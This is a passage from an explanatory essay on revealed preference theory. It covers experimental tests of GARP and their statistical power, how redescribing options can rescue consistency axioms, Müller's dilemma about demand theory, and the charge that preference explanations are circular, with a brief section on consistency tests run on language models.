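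On the first trip she buys between zero and two and a half pieces of cheese. A third of the time she buys more than one and two-thirds pieces, and her purchase would then have been cheaper at the second trip's prices. The same holds for bread on the second trip, with the prices reversed. Both happen with a probability of one in nine, so a shopper with no preferences passes the test eight times out of nine, and the test's power is about 11%.

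Tests of consistent choice usually detect random behaviour better when they use more budgets. Choi, Fisman and colleagues, in *Revealing Preferences Graphically*, simulated 25,000 random choosers facing 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 budgets. They warn that random behaviour is very likely to pass a test with as few decisions as experiments have usually collected. But a test's power also depends on where the budgets cross, and a well-designed test with eleven menus can detect nearly everybody who chooses at random.

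### An hour with cola and video clips

In *An Experiment on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Sippel (1994) tested 42 students at the University of Bonn. Each had to spend an hour in the laboratory with nothing to do except consume what they had ordered beforehand. There were eight goods: video clips, a computer game, magazines, cola, orange juice, coffee, sweets and snacks. Each student filled in ten order sheets, each with different prices and a different budget. Sippel then drew one sheet at random and supplied what was on it.

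This design deals with two weaknesses of ordinary shopping data. The students made all ten decisions in one sitting, so their tastes had little time to change, and they had a reason to take every sheet seriously. Most spent 30 to 40 minutes on the orders.

Five of the 12 students in one version of the experiment violated GARP, and so did 19 of the 30 in the other, which makes 57% altogether. The violations were mostly few and small. In the larger group the median student had one, out of a possible 45. Sippel also applied a stricter axiom, which doesn't excuse a student for being indifferent between two bundles, and counted how many failed it at different levels of efficiency:

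| Efficiency required | Students who fail, out of 42 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33 |
| 99.9% | 18 |
| 99% | 11 |
| 95% | 4 |
| 90% | 2 |

Fifteen of the 33 failures disappear if we overlook waste of up to a tenth of one percent of the budget. Sippel was reluctant to accept this as a defence of the theory. A lower standard ignores some of the revealed preferences, so it also makes the test easier for people who don't maximise anything. He described the power of his test as high but gave no figure for it, so it is hard to know how lenient a 95% standard is on these budgets.

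He also tested whether slips could explain the violations. He changed one order at a time, raising the amount of one good by between 2% and 100% and cutting another to keep spending the same. Students with many violations still had many, and consistent students rarely became inconsistent. He found changes that removed all of a student's violations only when the student had one or two. Many of the students who failed had that few, so slips may account for much of the 57%.

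The students clearly weren't choosing at random. Each favoured some goods and avoided others even at low prices, and several switched between cola and orange juice according to which was cheaper. Eleven students in the larger group corrected some of their orders. None ended up with more violations, and most ended up with fewer. This suggests that their first orders didn't fully match what they had in mind, although they may have been trying to make their answers look more orderly.

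### Crisps, juice and embarrassed economists

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids*, gave a simpler test to 31 second-graders, 42 sixth-graders and 55 economics undergraduates in Oregon. Each participant received eleven pages. Every page listed three to seven combinations of bags of crisps and boxes of juice, and the participant circled the one they liked best. Nobody had to calculate a budget. At the end, the experimenters picked a page and gave each participant the combination they had circled on it.

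For comparison, they simulated choosers who picked combinations at random, with the odds of each set by how many participants had chosen it. This is a more realistic benchmark than Bronars's, because the simulated choosers rarely pick combinations that few people want.

| | No violations | Average violations, out of 11 | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age about 7 | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Age about 11 | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
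| Age about 21 | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

The test had a power of about 98% against these random choosers, so a child who passed is unlikely to have done so by luck. Consistency improved between ages 7 and 11 but hardly at all after that. Sixth graders with better mathematics scores had somewhat fewer violations, but scores were available for only 37 pupils, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of seven-year-olds can choose rationally, because those who passed might fail a harder test.

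The researchers had first planned to use graduate students and economics professors as the adult standard. These people knew the theory, and said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they preferred. Most took an extreme combination from each page because they knew this would keep them consistent. For example, a person who always takes as much juice as possible can never violate GARP, since a utility function that puts juice before everything else fits all her choices.

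So a perfect score can come from a rule that has little to do with what somebody wants to eat. A utility function recovered from these choices would correctly predict further choices from similar lists, but it would probably do badly at predicting what the professors bought for lunch. The experimenters found out about the rule by asking, because the circled answers could not distinguish a professor protecting his reputation from one who loved juice.

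### Giving money away

Utility maximisation doesn't require selfishness. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) asked whether people's generosity could also come from a consistent ranking. Harbaugh and colleagues describe a version in which 142 college students divided money between themselves and another person under eight different budgets. The two goods were money for oneself and money for the other person, and the price of giving was the amount a student gave up for each dollar the other person received.

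Harbaugh and colleagues report that 9% of these students violated GARP at least once. Andreoni and Miller state in their abstract that over 98% made consistent choices, a figure that probably disregards very small violations. By either figure, these students were much more consistent than Sippel's. Harbaugh and colleagues suggest that people may have clearer preferences about sharing than about snacks, and note that eight budgets offer fewer opportunities for a violation than eleven. Simple rules also explain some of the consistency, since a student who keeps everything every time cannot violate GARP.

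Adena, Huck and Rasul (2017) studied the question outside the laboratory in *Testing consumer theory*. In 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to thousands of people asking for donations to a youth project. The letters differed in what an anonymous donor would add. For example, one group was told that he would add 50 cents to every euro given, and another that he would add €20 to a donation of any size.

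The flat €20 and the 50% match add the same amount to a donation of €40. The flat offer adds more to smaller donations, and the match adds more to larger ones. Suppose someone would give €60 under the flat offer, so that the project gets €80. Under the match, the same €60 would bring the project €90. If she gave less than €40 under the match, the flat offer would have brought the project more for the same donation, so her two choices together would violate GARP. If people are consistent, then, donations of at least €40 should be at least as common with the match as with the flat €20.

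Adena and colleagues made fourteen such comparisons between groups, and thirteen gave no significant evidence against the theory. They conclude that at least 80% of donors behaved consistently. But each recipient got only one letter, so no individual's choice could violate GARP by itself. The researchers inferred the 80% by comparing randomly formed groups, which they assumed had similar tastes. Only 780 of 18,725 recipients gave anything, so some comparisons might also have missed moderate violations.

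### Fifty decisions and household wealth

A test with more decisions can reveal more about each person. Choi and colleagues showed participants a budget line on a screen in each of 50 rounds. Participants clicked on a point on the line to divide tokens between two accounts, and the computer then paid out one of the accounts, picked at random. A participant who cared only about the average payout would put everything into the cheaper account, while one who wanted no risk would split the tokens equally.

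With so many crossing budgets, a random chooser has very little chance of passing. Choi and colleagues observe that choices almost always contain some violations, so they use the efficiency index instead of a simple pass or fail. To calibrate it, they simulated people who have a utility function but make mistakes, with larger losses of utility less likely. As the mistakes become rarer, the scores move from those of random choosers towards 1. A score of 0.9 is then evidence of roughly how error-prone a person is, provided that she has a utility function of the assumed kind.

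Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a similar task to a large panel of Dutch households. People with higher efficiency scores tended to be wealthier, even after controlling for income and education. This is one of the better reasons to think the index measures something besides skill at laboratory games. It doesn't show that consistency makes people wealthier, since a careful person may both save more and click more accurately. Being careful also doesn't require a stable ranking of everything one could buy.

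### Why household purchases seldom fail

Shopping records are often a weak test of consumer theory because the budgets in them barely cross. Suppose a household spends its whole income each year, and its income rises by 10% in a year when no price rises by more than 5%. It can now afford everything it could afford before, with money left over, but it could not have afforded this year's full set of purchases last year. Two such years can't violate GARP, even if the household chooses at random.

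When violations do turn up in shopping records, they are hard to interpret because tastes change over the months, people stock up on food that keeps, and households forget to report purchases.

In a 1973 study, Raymond Battalio and colleagues followed 38 patients in a psychiatric hospital who earned tokens for work and spent them in the hospital shop. The researchers avoided the problem of small price changes by changing the prices by large amounts from week to week. Half of the patients made inconsistent purchases. According to Sippel, however, errors in counting and classifying the goods could explain all but two of the inconsistencies, and some patients could also get food from visitors or buy it outside. The violation rate was therefore between 5% and 50%, depending on how one treats the errors.

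The law of demand is an even weaker test. Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a crowd of random choosers would obey it. Suppose bread costs €2 and cheese €3, and a thousand shoppers with €12 each pick a random point on the budget line. Each buys between zero and six loaves, and the average is three. If the price of bread rises to €3, each can buy at most four loaves, and the average falls to two. Bread sales drop by a third because €12 now buys less bread, even though preferences played no part in the choices.

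The average random shopper also buys two pieces of cheese at the original prices. A consumer with the utility function *xy* and €12 to spend would buy the same three loaves and two pieces of cheese. The two match at any prices because both spend half their money on each good. An economist who saw only the sales totals of a large crowd could therefore find no notable violation of GARP, and would recover a utility function that no shopper in the crowd has.

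Most rats and pigeons also pass this kind of test. Harbaugh and colleagues cite experiments in which the animals pressed levers for food. When the experimenters required more presses per unit of a food and compensated the animals for the lost purchasing power, 87% of the rats and 81% of the pigeons ate less of that food. Harbaugh and colleagues call these tests much less rigorous than the ones on humans.

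### Giving a theory credit only for what it rules out

If a theory permits nearly everything people could do, they will nearly always conform to it. Timothy Beatty and Ian Crawford (2011) took a remedy from the game theorist Reinhard Selten. They measure a theory's success as

*r* − *a*

where *r* is the share of people whose choices fit the theory and *a* is the share of all possible choices that would fit. A theory that permits everything scores zero even if everybody conforms, since *r* and *a* are then both 1. The best possible score is close to 1, for a theory that permits very little and that everybody obeys.

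In the test with two bread and cheese budgets, eight-ninths of all possible pairs of purchases satisfy GARP, so the theory would score only 0.11 even if every shopper in town passed. In the test with crisps and juice, 2% of random choosers passed, which gives a rough estimate of *a*. The theory then scores about 0.63 for the undergraduates and about 0.24 for the seven-year-olds. The seven-year-olds' pass rate of 26% on this more demanding test is therefore better evidence for utility maximisation than a pass rate of 100% on the bread and cheese test would be.

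Selten derived the subtraction from a set of axioms, and Crawford and De Rock point out that other axioms would give other formulas for combining the two numbers. The measure also gives every possible choice equal weight, including choices that no hungry person would make.

### How large an inconsistency a test can detect

Random choice is only one way of failing to maximise utility, and not a very realistic one. A consumer might follow a utility function nearly all the time and depart from it slightly. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026), in *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, ask how many purchases an economist needs to observe to detect a departure of at least a given size, whatever its form.

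They define the size of a departure, ε, as the average distance between what she would buy and what the most similar utility maximiser would buy. They assume that the economist observes her at randomly drawn prices and incomes, and that her purchases change smoothly, meaning that a small change in prices or income changes what she buys by at most *L* times as much, for some known number *L*. With enough observations, any equally smooth function that fits her purchases must be close to her actual behaviour nearly everywhere. If her behaviour is far from that of every utility maximiser, none will fit her purchases, and the test rejects utility maximisation.

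For ℓ goods and a probability δ of missing the departure, the number of purchases that is enough grows no faster than

(1/ε²) × [(*L*/ε)^(ℓ+1) × ln²(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)]

Lowering δ requires few extra purchases because it enters the formula only through a logarithm, but detecting smaller departures requires many more. Halving ε multiplies the larger term by at least 2⁵, or 32, with two goods, and by at least 2¹¹, or 2,048, with eight goods, as in Sippel's laboratory. The formula gives an upper limit for the worst case, so an actual test may need far fewer purchases. Still, it shows why ten order sheets can rule out large departures but provide little evidence about slight ones.

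Gauthier and colleagues also simulated 500 consumers who each spent fixed shares of their budget on four goods, then disturbed the purchases in a way that no utility function could produce. Even though prices varied more than in most real data, which makes violations easier to find, a test of plain utility maximisation needed a large number of purchases to catch a small disturbance 90% of the time. A test of expected utility needed only a modest number. This large difference in sensitivity may partly explain why people pass the first test and fail the second on the same amount of data.

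The result is hard to apply directly because an economist seldom knows how the prices in her data came about and can't observe *L*. Gauthier and colleagues say that they offer a theoretical foundation, not a ready procedure. Even so, the result changes what she can claim when a household passes the test. She can say that the household probably departs from maximising utility by no more than a certain amount, rather than that it maximises utility.

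### Language models

Researchers have also run such tests on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) had an early OpenAI model divide budgets in tasks about risk, time, sharing and food. Its answers were more consistent than those of human subjects, but the consistency depended on how the choices were worded. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked many models which of two described outcomes was preferable, then fitted utility functions to the answers, allowing for some randomness. More capable models produced fewer cycles, and the functions fitted their answers better.

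High scores on these tests are evidence that the answers aren't random, but weaker evidence about what produces the answers. The professors in Harbaugh and colleagues' study passed by following a rule, and a model could likewise pass by always favouring the larger number in a question, or by imitating the many descriptions of how a rational consumer chooses. The effect of wording is a more direct problem, because if a model divides the same budget differently when the question is rephrased, a utility function fitted to one phrasing can't be relied on for the other, however well it fits.

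Sippel's students also knew that they might spend the next hour with whatever they had ordered, whereas a model that picks one hypothetical outcome over another doesn't bring about either. An experimenter would have to watch the model act to find out whether the function fitted to its answers also predicts what it does when it can act.

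## What a violation refutes: tastes, beliefs and the description of options

The shopper who bought (1, 2) on one trip and (2, 1) on the next violated GARP, but she may still have had a consistent ranking of bread and cheese on each trip. Perhaps she liked cheese less by the second trip, or noticed then that it was mouldy. An economist who takes her purchases as evidence against utility maximisation has to assume that neither her tastes nor her beliefs about the goods changed between the trips.

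The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists can't derive a prediction from one hypothesis alone. They also need assumptions, for example about how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. Quine extended this point from physics to all our beliefs in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951). In the shopper's case, the hypothesis is that she buys what she ranks highest, and the assumptions are about her tastes, her beliefs, the menu and what exactly she bought.

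### The assumptions behind a violation

The shopper's tastes and her beliefs about the goods must stay the same from one choice to the next. Constant tastes are easier to believe of Sippel's students than of a household over several years. The beliefs needn't be true, since a shopper who wrongly thinks on both trips that the cheese is organic can still choose consistently.

The economist must also know everything she bought. The Tinbergen Institute cites a 1988 result by Hal Varian, according to which nobody can test GARP without observing all the goods and prices. Suppose the shop also sold jam, which the observer didn't record:

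| | Bread | Cheese | Jam | She buys | She spends | The other trip's purchases cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip 1 | €1 | €2 | €2 | 1 loaf, 2 cheese | €5 | €6 |
| Trip 2 | €2 | €1 | €1 | 2 loaves, 1 cheese, 1 jam | €6 | €4 |

The bread and cheese are the same as before and still seem to violate GARP. But on the first trip she couldn't afford everything she bought on the second, so only the second trip reveals a preference and there is no contradiction. Economists often avoid the problem by assuming that her ranking of bread and cheese doesn't depend on how much jam she has, but this is a further assumption that could be false. A laboratory doesn't solve the problem completely, because a subject choosing food there may be planning to buy noodles afterwards.

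What people already own causes a similar problem. Müller (2004), in *Autodetermination in Microeconomics*, imagines giving someone a voucher for either 30 kiwis and 2 carrots or 2 kiwis and 30 carrots. She takes the kiwis, but she has 90 carrots at home, so her choice shows only that she prefers 30 kiwis and 92 carrots to 2 kiwis and 120 carrots. To test the original bundles, the experimenter could burn down her house before giving her the voucher. Müller objects that this is illegal and that people who have just lost everything may not have the preferences of ordinary shoppers. The experimenter would know that she had no other carrots, but could no longer assume that her tastes had stayed the same.

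The menu can also affect a choice by changing the chooser's beliefs about the options. In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and she would rather go than stay at home. If he offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, she stays at home. She has chosen tea over home from one menu and home over tea from a larger one, which violates the weak axiom. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain how a single ranking can account for both choices. She likes tea in a house without cocaine best, then staying at home, then tea in a house with cocaine. When he offers only tea, she doesn't know whether the house has cocaine and thinks the visit worth the risk. When he offers cocaine as well, she learns that it does, but her ranking stays the same.

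### The last apple

In Sen's best-known example, a dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket or take nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Call the first apple *y*, the second *z* and taking nothing *x*. She chooses *x* from the menu {*x*, *y*} and *y* from the menu {*x*, *y*, *z*}, so adding an apple has reversed her choice between *x* and *y* without giving her any new information. No ranking that puts one above the other fits both choices.

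The guest's choices make sense to anyone who knows about table manners, but someone who knew the options only as letters would call her inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

*The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen, 2011) quotes the game theorist Ken Binmore's reply that when a consistency condition seems to fail, we should first ask whether we have modelled the choice properly. Taking the last apple is rude but taking one of two isn't, so "taking an apple" covers two different options here. Suppose the guest gives a utility of 2 to an apple that leaves another for somebody else, 1 to nothing and 0 to the last apple. She then picks the option with the highest utility from each menu,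 so her choices don't violate the condition.

Bossert and Suzumura restore consistency by treating the norm as a limit on what she may choose, rather than by counting the apple as two different options. When there is one apple, only *x* is permissible, so her choices fit a ranking in which an apple is always better than nothing. Both accounts fit what she did, but in one she wouldn't enjoy the last apple, while in Bossert and Suzumura's she wants it and holds back.

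Lehtinen accepts that redescription removes the violation but denies that it helps Binmore, who wants to attribute preferences without any assumptions about psychology. The observer can find the right description only if he already knows about etiquette and assumes that the guest cares about it. An observer who had only her choices would have no reason to describe the apple by how many others were in the basket rather than by, say, the time of day.

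### How finely to describe an option

If we can redescribe options however we like, no choices can violate any consistency axiom. Take someone who chooses an apple over a banana, a banana over a cherry and a cherry over an apple. We can count an apple instead of a banana and an apple instead of a cherry as different options, and likewise for the other fruits. The three menus then contain six different options. If we give each chosen option a utility of 1 and each rejected one a utility of 0, the function fits all three choices. The same method works for any choices from any menus. Distinguishing options by date is also enough to prevent violations across days. If bread today and bread tomorrow count as different goods, purchases on different days can't be inconsistent with each other.

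Bossert and Suzumura's method has the same weakness, since they deliberately put no restrictions on what counts as a norm. An economist who makes up the norm after seeing the choices can forbid everything the person didn't take, and then any choices fit.

Expected utility can also escape refutation in this way. In Allais's choices, someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain 100 million francs. Someone who takes D and draws the same ticket also gets nothing, but gave up only an 11% chance of 100 million. Suppose we count these as different outcomes because the first involves bitter regret, and assign a utility of −2 to nothing with regret, 0 to an ordinary nothing, 1 to 100 million and 1.2 to 500 million. Expected utility is then 1 for A, 0.99 for B, 0.11 for C and 0.12 for D, so preferring A to B and D to C no longer violates the independence axiom. *Expected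 Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli, 2020) discusses this defence. *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) compares how well the defence handles Allais's choices, Sen's examples and cases in which people don't know the probabilities.

The philosopher John Broome proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Good manners are a reason to prefer taking one of two apples to taking the last one, so these count as two options and the guest is consistent. But it would be irrational to care whether one's apple replaced a banana or a cherry if everything else is the same. An apple is therefore one option on both menus, and the person whose choices run in a circle really has violated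 transitivity.

Broome's rule gives the axioms some content again, but whoever applies it has to decide which preferences are rational. This is hard to decide for Allais's choices. If it is rational to feel worse about getting nothing after turning down a fortune, the people who choose A and D may be consistent; otherwise, they have violated independence. Two economists could agree about what people chose but disagree about whether the choices were consistent, because they disagree about whether such regret is rational. Critics object that this makes consistency depend on a value judgement, which economists had hoped to avoid by starting from choices. Broome accepted the dependence and used it against philosophers who think that preferences need only be consistent to be rational. If any preference is rational, his rule allows every distinction, and the requirement of consistency has no content.

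The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests limiting the utilities instead of the descriptions. For example, an economist might let regret lower utility, but only by the same formula in every gamble. A formula that fits Allais's choices could then fail to fit choices in other gambles. Schwarz reports that Mongin and Baccelli consider it "utterly unpractical" to develop such models of regret, and he concedes that they may be right.

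Broome's rule is meant for judging whether people are rational. Someone who only wants to predict choices may need a different rule, one that distinguishes options whenever the chooser does, even if the distinction is irrational. In one of Müller's examples, a superstitious shopper refuses to buy cheese that costs exactly $13. If the price makes no rational difference, this cheese counts under Broome's rule as the same good as cheese at $12.90. A shopkeeper would do better to treat them as different goods, because the shopper does.

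It can be hard to discover how a person describes her options to herself. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, Rubinstein and Salant (2008) imagine somebody who receives the files of two job candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and chooses A. An observer concludes that she prefers A as a candidate. In fact she hasn't read the files and always picks the one on top. If B's file is on top the next day and she picks it, the observer will think she has contradicted herself, although she has followed the same rule both times.

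### Whether the tests are about preferences at all

The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff, then publishing as Grüne, thought these difficulties undermine the whole practice of testing preference axioms on choices. In *The Problems of Testing Preference Axioms with Revealed Preference Theory* (Grüne 2004), he argues that it is unclear what such tests examine and that their results are ambiguous. He adds that there are plausible reasons for the axioms of choice to fail, and that the tests involve unstated assumptions about beliefs. He concludes that we can learn little, if anything, from the tests about whether people's preferences satisfy the axioms or whether people maximise.

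The argument depends on the difference between an axiom about choices, such as GARP or the weak axiom, and an axiom about preferences, such as transitivity. Sen's guest violates the weak axiom despite having transitive preferences. Conversely, the professors who always took the most extreme combination of crisps and juice would have satisfied GARP even if their real preferences for snacks were cyclical. Rubinstein and Salant imagine someone who, through some mental fault, always chooses what makes her least happy. Her choices are consistent, but the ranking that fits them is the opposite of her own.

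Grüne is right that a violation rate isn't an estimate of how many people have intransitive preferences, but his conclusion is too strong for a well-designed experiment. To explain all of Sippel's violations by changing tastes, one would have to suppose that more than half of his students changed their tastes within about forty minutes, and in ways that happened to conflict with their earlier orders. That is possible, but slips are a more plausible explanation, and Sippel also found that they could account for many of the violations. Neither explanation requires a student to have circular preferences. So the experiment is better evidence against the claim that people always choose what they most prefer than against the claim that their preferences are transitive.

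### Müller's dilemma

Müller argues that demand theory is either empty or false. He divides it into two claims about a shopper. The first is that there is a complete and transitive ranking of all bundles in which more is better. The second is that there is a ranking in which whatever she buys is at least as good as anything cheaper. Nothing she does could refute either claim by itself. A ranking of the first kind can be defined without knowing anything about her, for instance by ranking bundles by the quantity of bread times the quantity of cheese. A ranking that makes all bundles equally good satisfies the second claim.

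The theory can be refuted only when it requires one ranking to do both. Müller compares this to "there are white horses", which requires more than that there are horses and that there are white things. His example is a tea drinker whose purchases violate the combined claim in the same way as the two trips for bread and cheese. Duhem's point applies here inside the theory, because no observation can separately test the parts of even its core.

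Müller then finds a false prediction in the case of a Giffen good, which a person buys less of when its price falls. Suppose a woman drinks six cups of tea a day and spends €1.20 on them. She prefers Darjeeling, at 30 cents a cup, to Yunnan, at 15 cents, so she drinks as much Darjeeling as she can afford, which is two cups, and four cups of Yunnan. If the price of Yunnan falls to 10 cents, she can afford three cups of each, so she drinks less Yunnan than before.

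Yunnan is also an inferior good for her, meaning she buys less of it when she has more to spend. With €1.35 at the old prices, she would also have drunk three cups of each. According to demand theory, every Giffen good is inferior. A price cut makes a good cheaper relative to other goods, which by itself never leads a utility maximiser to buy less of it, but the cut also makes her better off. If she buys less of the good overall, it must be because she buys less of it when she is better off.

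Müller's counterexample is a brand of champagne that cost about $5 a bottle in the 1980s. Students bought more of it for their parties when they had more money, so it wasn't an inferior good. When the price fell to $3, they bought less, although connoisseurs couldn't tell the cheaper bottles from those sold at the old price in a blind test. Hosts thought it improper to serve cheap champagne, and most switched to another brand that cost $5. Müller presents this as a true story but gives no sales figures. If it is true, the champagne was a Giffen good without being inferior.

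The failed assumption is that people's ranking of goods doesn't depend on prices. An economist could drop it by describing the goods as "champagne at $5" and "champagne at $3". Müller replies that this would end the theory, because every price change would change the things the shopper ranks. Economists could no longer use what she bought at one set of prices to predict what she would buy at another.

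Müller thinks that economists can avoid the dilemma by accepting that demand theory is partly a set of norms. They needn't give up the theory when students judge champagne by its price, because they can use it to criticise the students for doing so. He compares this to Galileo's claim that a feather and a stone fall equally fast in a vacuum. For decades, every experiment seemed to contradict the claim, but physicists kept it and worked until they could make good enough vacuums. Likewise, economists have to create the conditions for their theory by persuading people to live up to it. People can refuse, sometimes for good reasons. A shopper may turn down a bargain because she thinks the price is low only because poor countries are exploited, and then economists need a moral argument to persuade her.

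The comparison with Galileo fails because physicists can check with a pressure gauge that a jar contains almost no air before they drop the feather, so the feather could still fall slowly and prove them wrong. Economists who persuade shoppers to follow the axioms, and then observe that they do, have tested only whether the persuasion worked. To run a test like Galileo's, they would need a way to identify rational shoppers that didn't depend on whether their purchases fit the theory. Müller may still be right that demand theory has a normative part, but that part doesn't make the theory's predictions true.

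### When a rescue is legitimate

Scientists in other fields often save a theory from a failed prediction, and some important discoveries began that way. In the 1840s, Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's theory predicted. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to where he had calculated it would be. Le Verrier later explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, but nobody found the planet he proposed, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the irregularity without one. Both proposals were legitimate when he made them, because other people could look for the planets.

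Rescues in the theory of choice can meet the same standard. If the guest left the last apple out of politeness, she should take it once the host mentions a crate of apples in the kitchen, and she should also leave the last plum. If she does neither, the redescription has failed. If the hosts gave up the cheaper champagne because of what guests would think, students who drank alone should have bought more of it after the price cut. An experimenter who suspects that tastes have changed can offer the first budget again at the end, and someone who suspects an unrecorded jar of jam can look in the kitchen. By contrast, saying that an apple chosen instead of a banana is a different option from an apple chosen instead of a cherry leads to no prediction that could fail, because no other menu contains either option.

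Binmore uses a similar standard in a dispute about the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by choosing Hawk whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both chose Dove. About half of inexperienced players choose Dove. Some economists explain this by supposing that players care about how much the other player gets, which would make Dove the choice that best satisfies their preferences. According to Lehtinen, Binmore objects that players behave very differently after some practice, so a utility function fitted to their first games won't predict their later ones. Lehtinen agrees that results should carry over to new circumstances, but denies that this standard is specific to revealed preference. He also points out that researchers who infer players' preferences by assuming that a theory of play is correct can't use the same experiment to test that theory.

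Researchers should check consistent choices as carefully as inconsistent ones. Lehtinen describes a man who loathes milk but drinks two glasses when Bedouin hosts offer them, because someone has told him that having fewer is extremely rude. On another occasion he accepts one glass and refuses a second because he can't manage more. If an observer records only whether he took milk, his choices are perfectly consistent and seem to show that he likes it. An economist who looked for a better description only after a violation would therefore fail to predict that he always refuses milk at home in Germany.

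## Whether preferences can explain the choices that reveal them

An economist may say that a shopper bought cheese rather than jam because she preferred cheese, when his only evidence of the preference is that she bought it. The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson complained of this circularity in *Economic Philosophy* (1962). In her summary, utility is whatever makes people want to buy a good, and our evidence that a good has utility is that people want to buy it. If there is nothing more to utility than this, saying that the shopper bought the cheese because it had more utility for her only repeats that she bought it.

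The objection can be set out as an argument:

1. To say that someone prefers cheese to jam is only to say that she chooses cheese when she could have jam.
2. Nothing explains itself.
3. So her preference for cheese doesn't explain why she chooses it.

People who hold the mental-state view reject the first premise. Some who hold the behavioural view accept the whole argument and say economists never needed such explanations. Others accept the premises but deny that the conclusion follows, because a pattern covering many choices isn't the same as any one of them.

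### Definitions, explanations and inferences

A definition, an explanation or an inference can be circular. Defining utility as what people prefer and preference as a ranking by utility would be circular. Revealed preference theorists avoid this by using prices and receipts, without reference to utility, to determine which bundles are revealed preferred to which. These comparisons then limit the numbers that a utility function can assign.

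An explanation is circular if it explains a fact by restating it. In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a candidate in a medical examination says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. This answer is poor but not quite empty, since it rules out the possibility that the patients fell asleep because it was late. Similarly, "she took the coffee because she prefers it" rules out the possibility that she picked up the wrong cup or that the tea had run out.

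An inference is circular if it relies on its own conclusion. An economist would reason in a circle if he inferred from a shopper's purchase of cheese that she prefers cheese, then counted the same purchase as confirmation that she buys what she prefers. But it is legitimate to infer a cause from its effect and then explain the effect by that cause. Someone who sees footprints in the snow infers that a person walked there, and explains the footprints by the walk. The walk is distinct from the footprints, so other evidence, such as footage from a camera at the gate, could show that nobody came.

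Robinson's two statements could be related in the same harmless way. If utility is something in the shopper that leads her to buy cheese, her purchase can be both an effect of it and evidence for it. The circularity is a problem only if a preference is nothing more than the choice it is meant to explain, or if that choice is the only possible evidence for or against it.

### Economics without psychology

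Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strict form of the behavioural view in "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008). Dietrich and List (2016), who criticise the essay in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in it: economists should test their theories only on evidence about choices; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. By the second claim, the utility functions *xy* and ln *x* + ln *y* are the same theory of how someone buys amounts *x* of bread and *y* of cheese, so there is no further question about whether bread gives the buyer less and less satisfaction.

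Binmore accepts the conclusion of the argument from Robinson's circle. In a passage that Vredenburgh (2023) quotes in *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences*, he gives the name "Causal Utility Fallacy" to the claim that someone chooses *b* over *a* because *b* has more utility for her. He also denies that she chooses *b* because she prefers it. He thinks we call *b* preferred, and give it the higher number, because she chooses it. On this view, a utility function is a record of choices that economists can use for prediction, so it doesn't cause those choices.

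Economists can have good reasons to leave psychology out even if they think that preferences are in the mind. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, points out that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long calculation. Psychologists agree that people choose in different ways in different circumstances, but disagree about how these processes work. Economists have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons, whose minds presumably differ from ours. If the choices are consistent, the same mathematics fits them all, and someone forecasting the effect of a tax on coffee doesn't need to know which drinkers deliberate and which buy it out of habit.

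Beck replies that the mental-state view can have the same advantage. Functionalists, for instance, hold that something is a mental state because of the causal role it plays, whatever it is made of, just as anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap, whether it has a spring or a trapdoor. If a preference is whatever plays a certain role in producing choices, an economist can attribute one to a person without knowing how her mind or brain performs that role. Dietrich and List likewise agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economics shouldn't be reduced to neuroscience, but deny that it should therefore do without the mind.

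### Coffee one morning, tea the next

Thoma's main argument is that the preferences in economists' models are too detailed to be ordinary states of mind. She imagines that her flatmate sees her drink coffee one morning and tea the next, although both were available each time. He knows her well and can explain both choices. She drank coffee on the first day because she likes its taste better. On the second day, she had an important meeting and thought tea would make her less nervous.

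If he models this with only two options, coffee and tea, no single strict preference fits both mornings. Indifference doesn't explain her choices either, because he knows that on either day she would have looked for her chosen drink if he had misplaced it, rather than switch to the other. Nor did her tastes change overnight. So he has to describe the options in more detail, as coffee or tea on a day with an important meeting, and coffee or tea on a day without one.

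He will have to add more to explain her choices on other mornings. Her choice may depend on how good the coffee in the house is, whether the tea is running out, whether she is late, and whether she wants to impress a visiting tea drinker. His model ends up ranking outcomes such as drinking decent coffee, in a hurry, with no meeting and plenty of tea left for the flatmate. Thoma sees no reason to think that the woman has an attitude to each of these outcomes. She likes coffee, she wants to be calm before meetings, and on a given morning these simpler attitudes lead her to choose coffee or tea.

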